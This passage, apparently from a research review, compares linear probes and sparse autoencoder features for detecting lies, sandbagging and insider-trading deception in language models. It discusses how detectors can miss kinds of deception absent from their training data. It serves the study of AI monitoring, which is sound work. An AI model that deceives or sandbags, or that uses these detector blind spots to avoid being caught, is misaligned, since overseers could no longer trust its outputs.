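Even with perfect labels, there may be no internal feature of deception to detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda imagine a model that is just a lookup table of stored responses. Some of the responses might be deceptive, but the entries would have nothing internal in common, so a probe trained on some of the lies couldn't detect the others. The table would be easy to decompose, but naming each entry wouldn't reveal which ones are lies. More realistically, a model might work like a chess program, which can keep finding the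 same kind of attack through search without representing that kind of attack anywhere.

### Depth, labels or method?

Depth alone explains few of these failures. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a plain probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, but SAE latents at the same layer did not. Moustafa and colleagues made a similar comparison for lies at layer 31 of the 46-layer Gemma 2 27B and found that the two methods did about equally well. But most scores were close to chance, so the comparison could show little loss from using the SAE.

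The choice of training examples explains more. After training on every kind of lie in their study, Ying and colleagues could detect all of them at a single middle layer. Moustafa and colleagues compared training on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions and a mixture of the three. Each single type worked best on some tests, but the mixture never did. However, their mixture didn't include the kinds of lie used in the tests, whereas Ying and colleagues' training examples did. Varied examples may therefore help only when they include the kind of deception the detector will later face, which is hard to arrange for a kind that nobody has seen.

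Human-readable descriptions can make up for some of this. Yoo and Skapars took the 100 directions along which their role-play data varied most and had a language model describe each one and judge whether it would apply to other situations. A probe limited to the 19 highest-rated directions raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The directions came from principal component analysis, not an SAE, so unsupervised directions in a middle layer can be useful even where SAEs have performed poorly.

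SAEs may also miss features related to deception. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs recovered mainly the most common features, and a model's own lies are presumably rare in the text used to train them.

Marks argues that interpretability should be most valuable where researchers can't collect data that isolates the behavior they worry about. For example, a model might tell users what it thinks is true or what it thinks they believe, and the two often match in ordinary data. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this problem would be common if researchers put as much effort into the data as into interpretability.

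None of these studies compared SAE latents with a plain probe on the same lies at several layers of one model, which would test the effect of depth directly. If the latents fell further behind the probe in deeper layers, depth would be part of the problem. The first layers might not provide a useful comparison, though. If a plain probe finds almost nothing there, as in Boxo and colleagues' experiment, an SAE has almost no signal to preserve, however well it reconstructs the layer.
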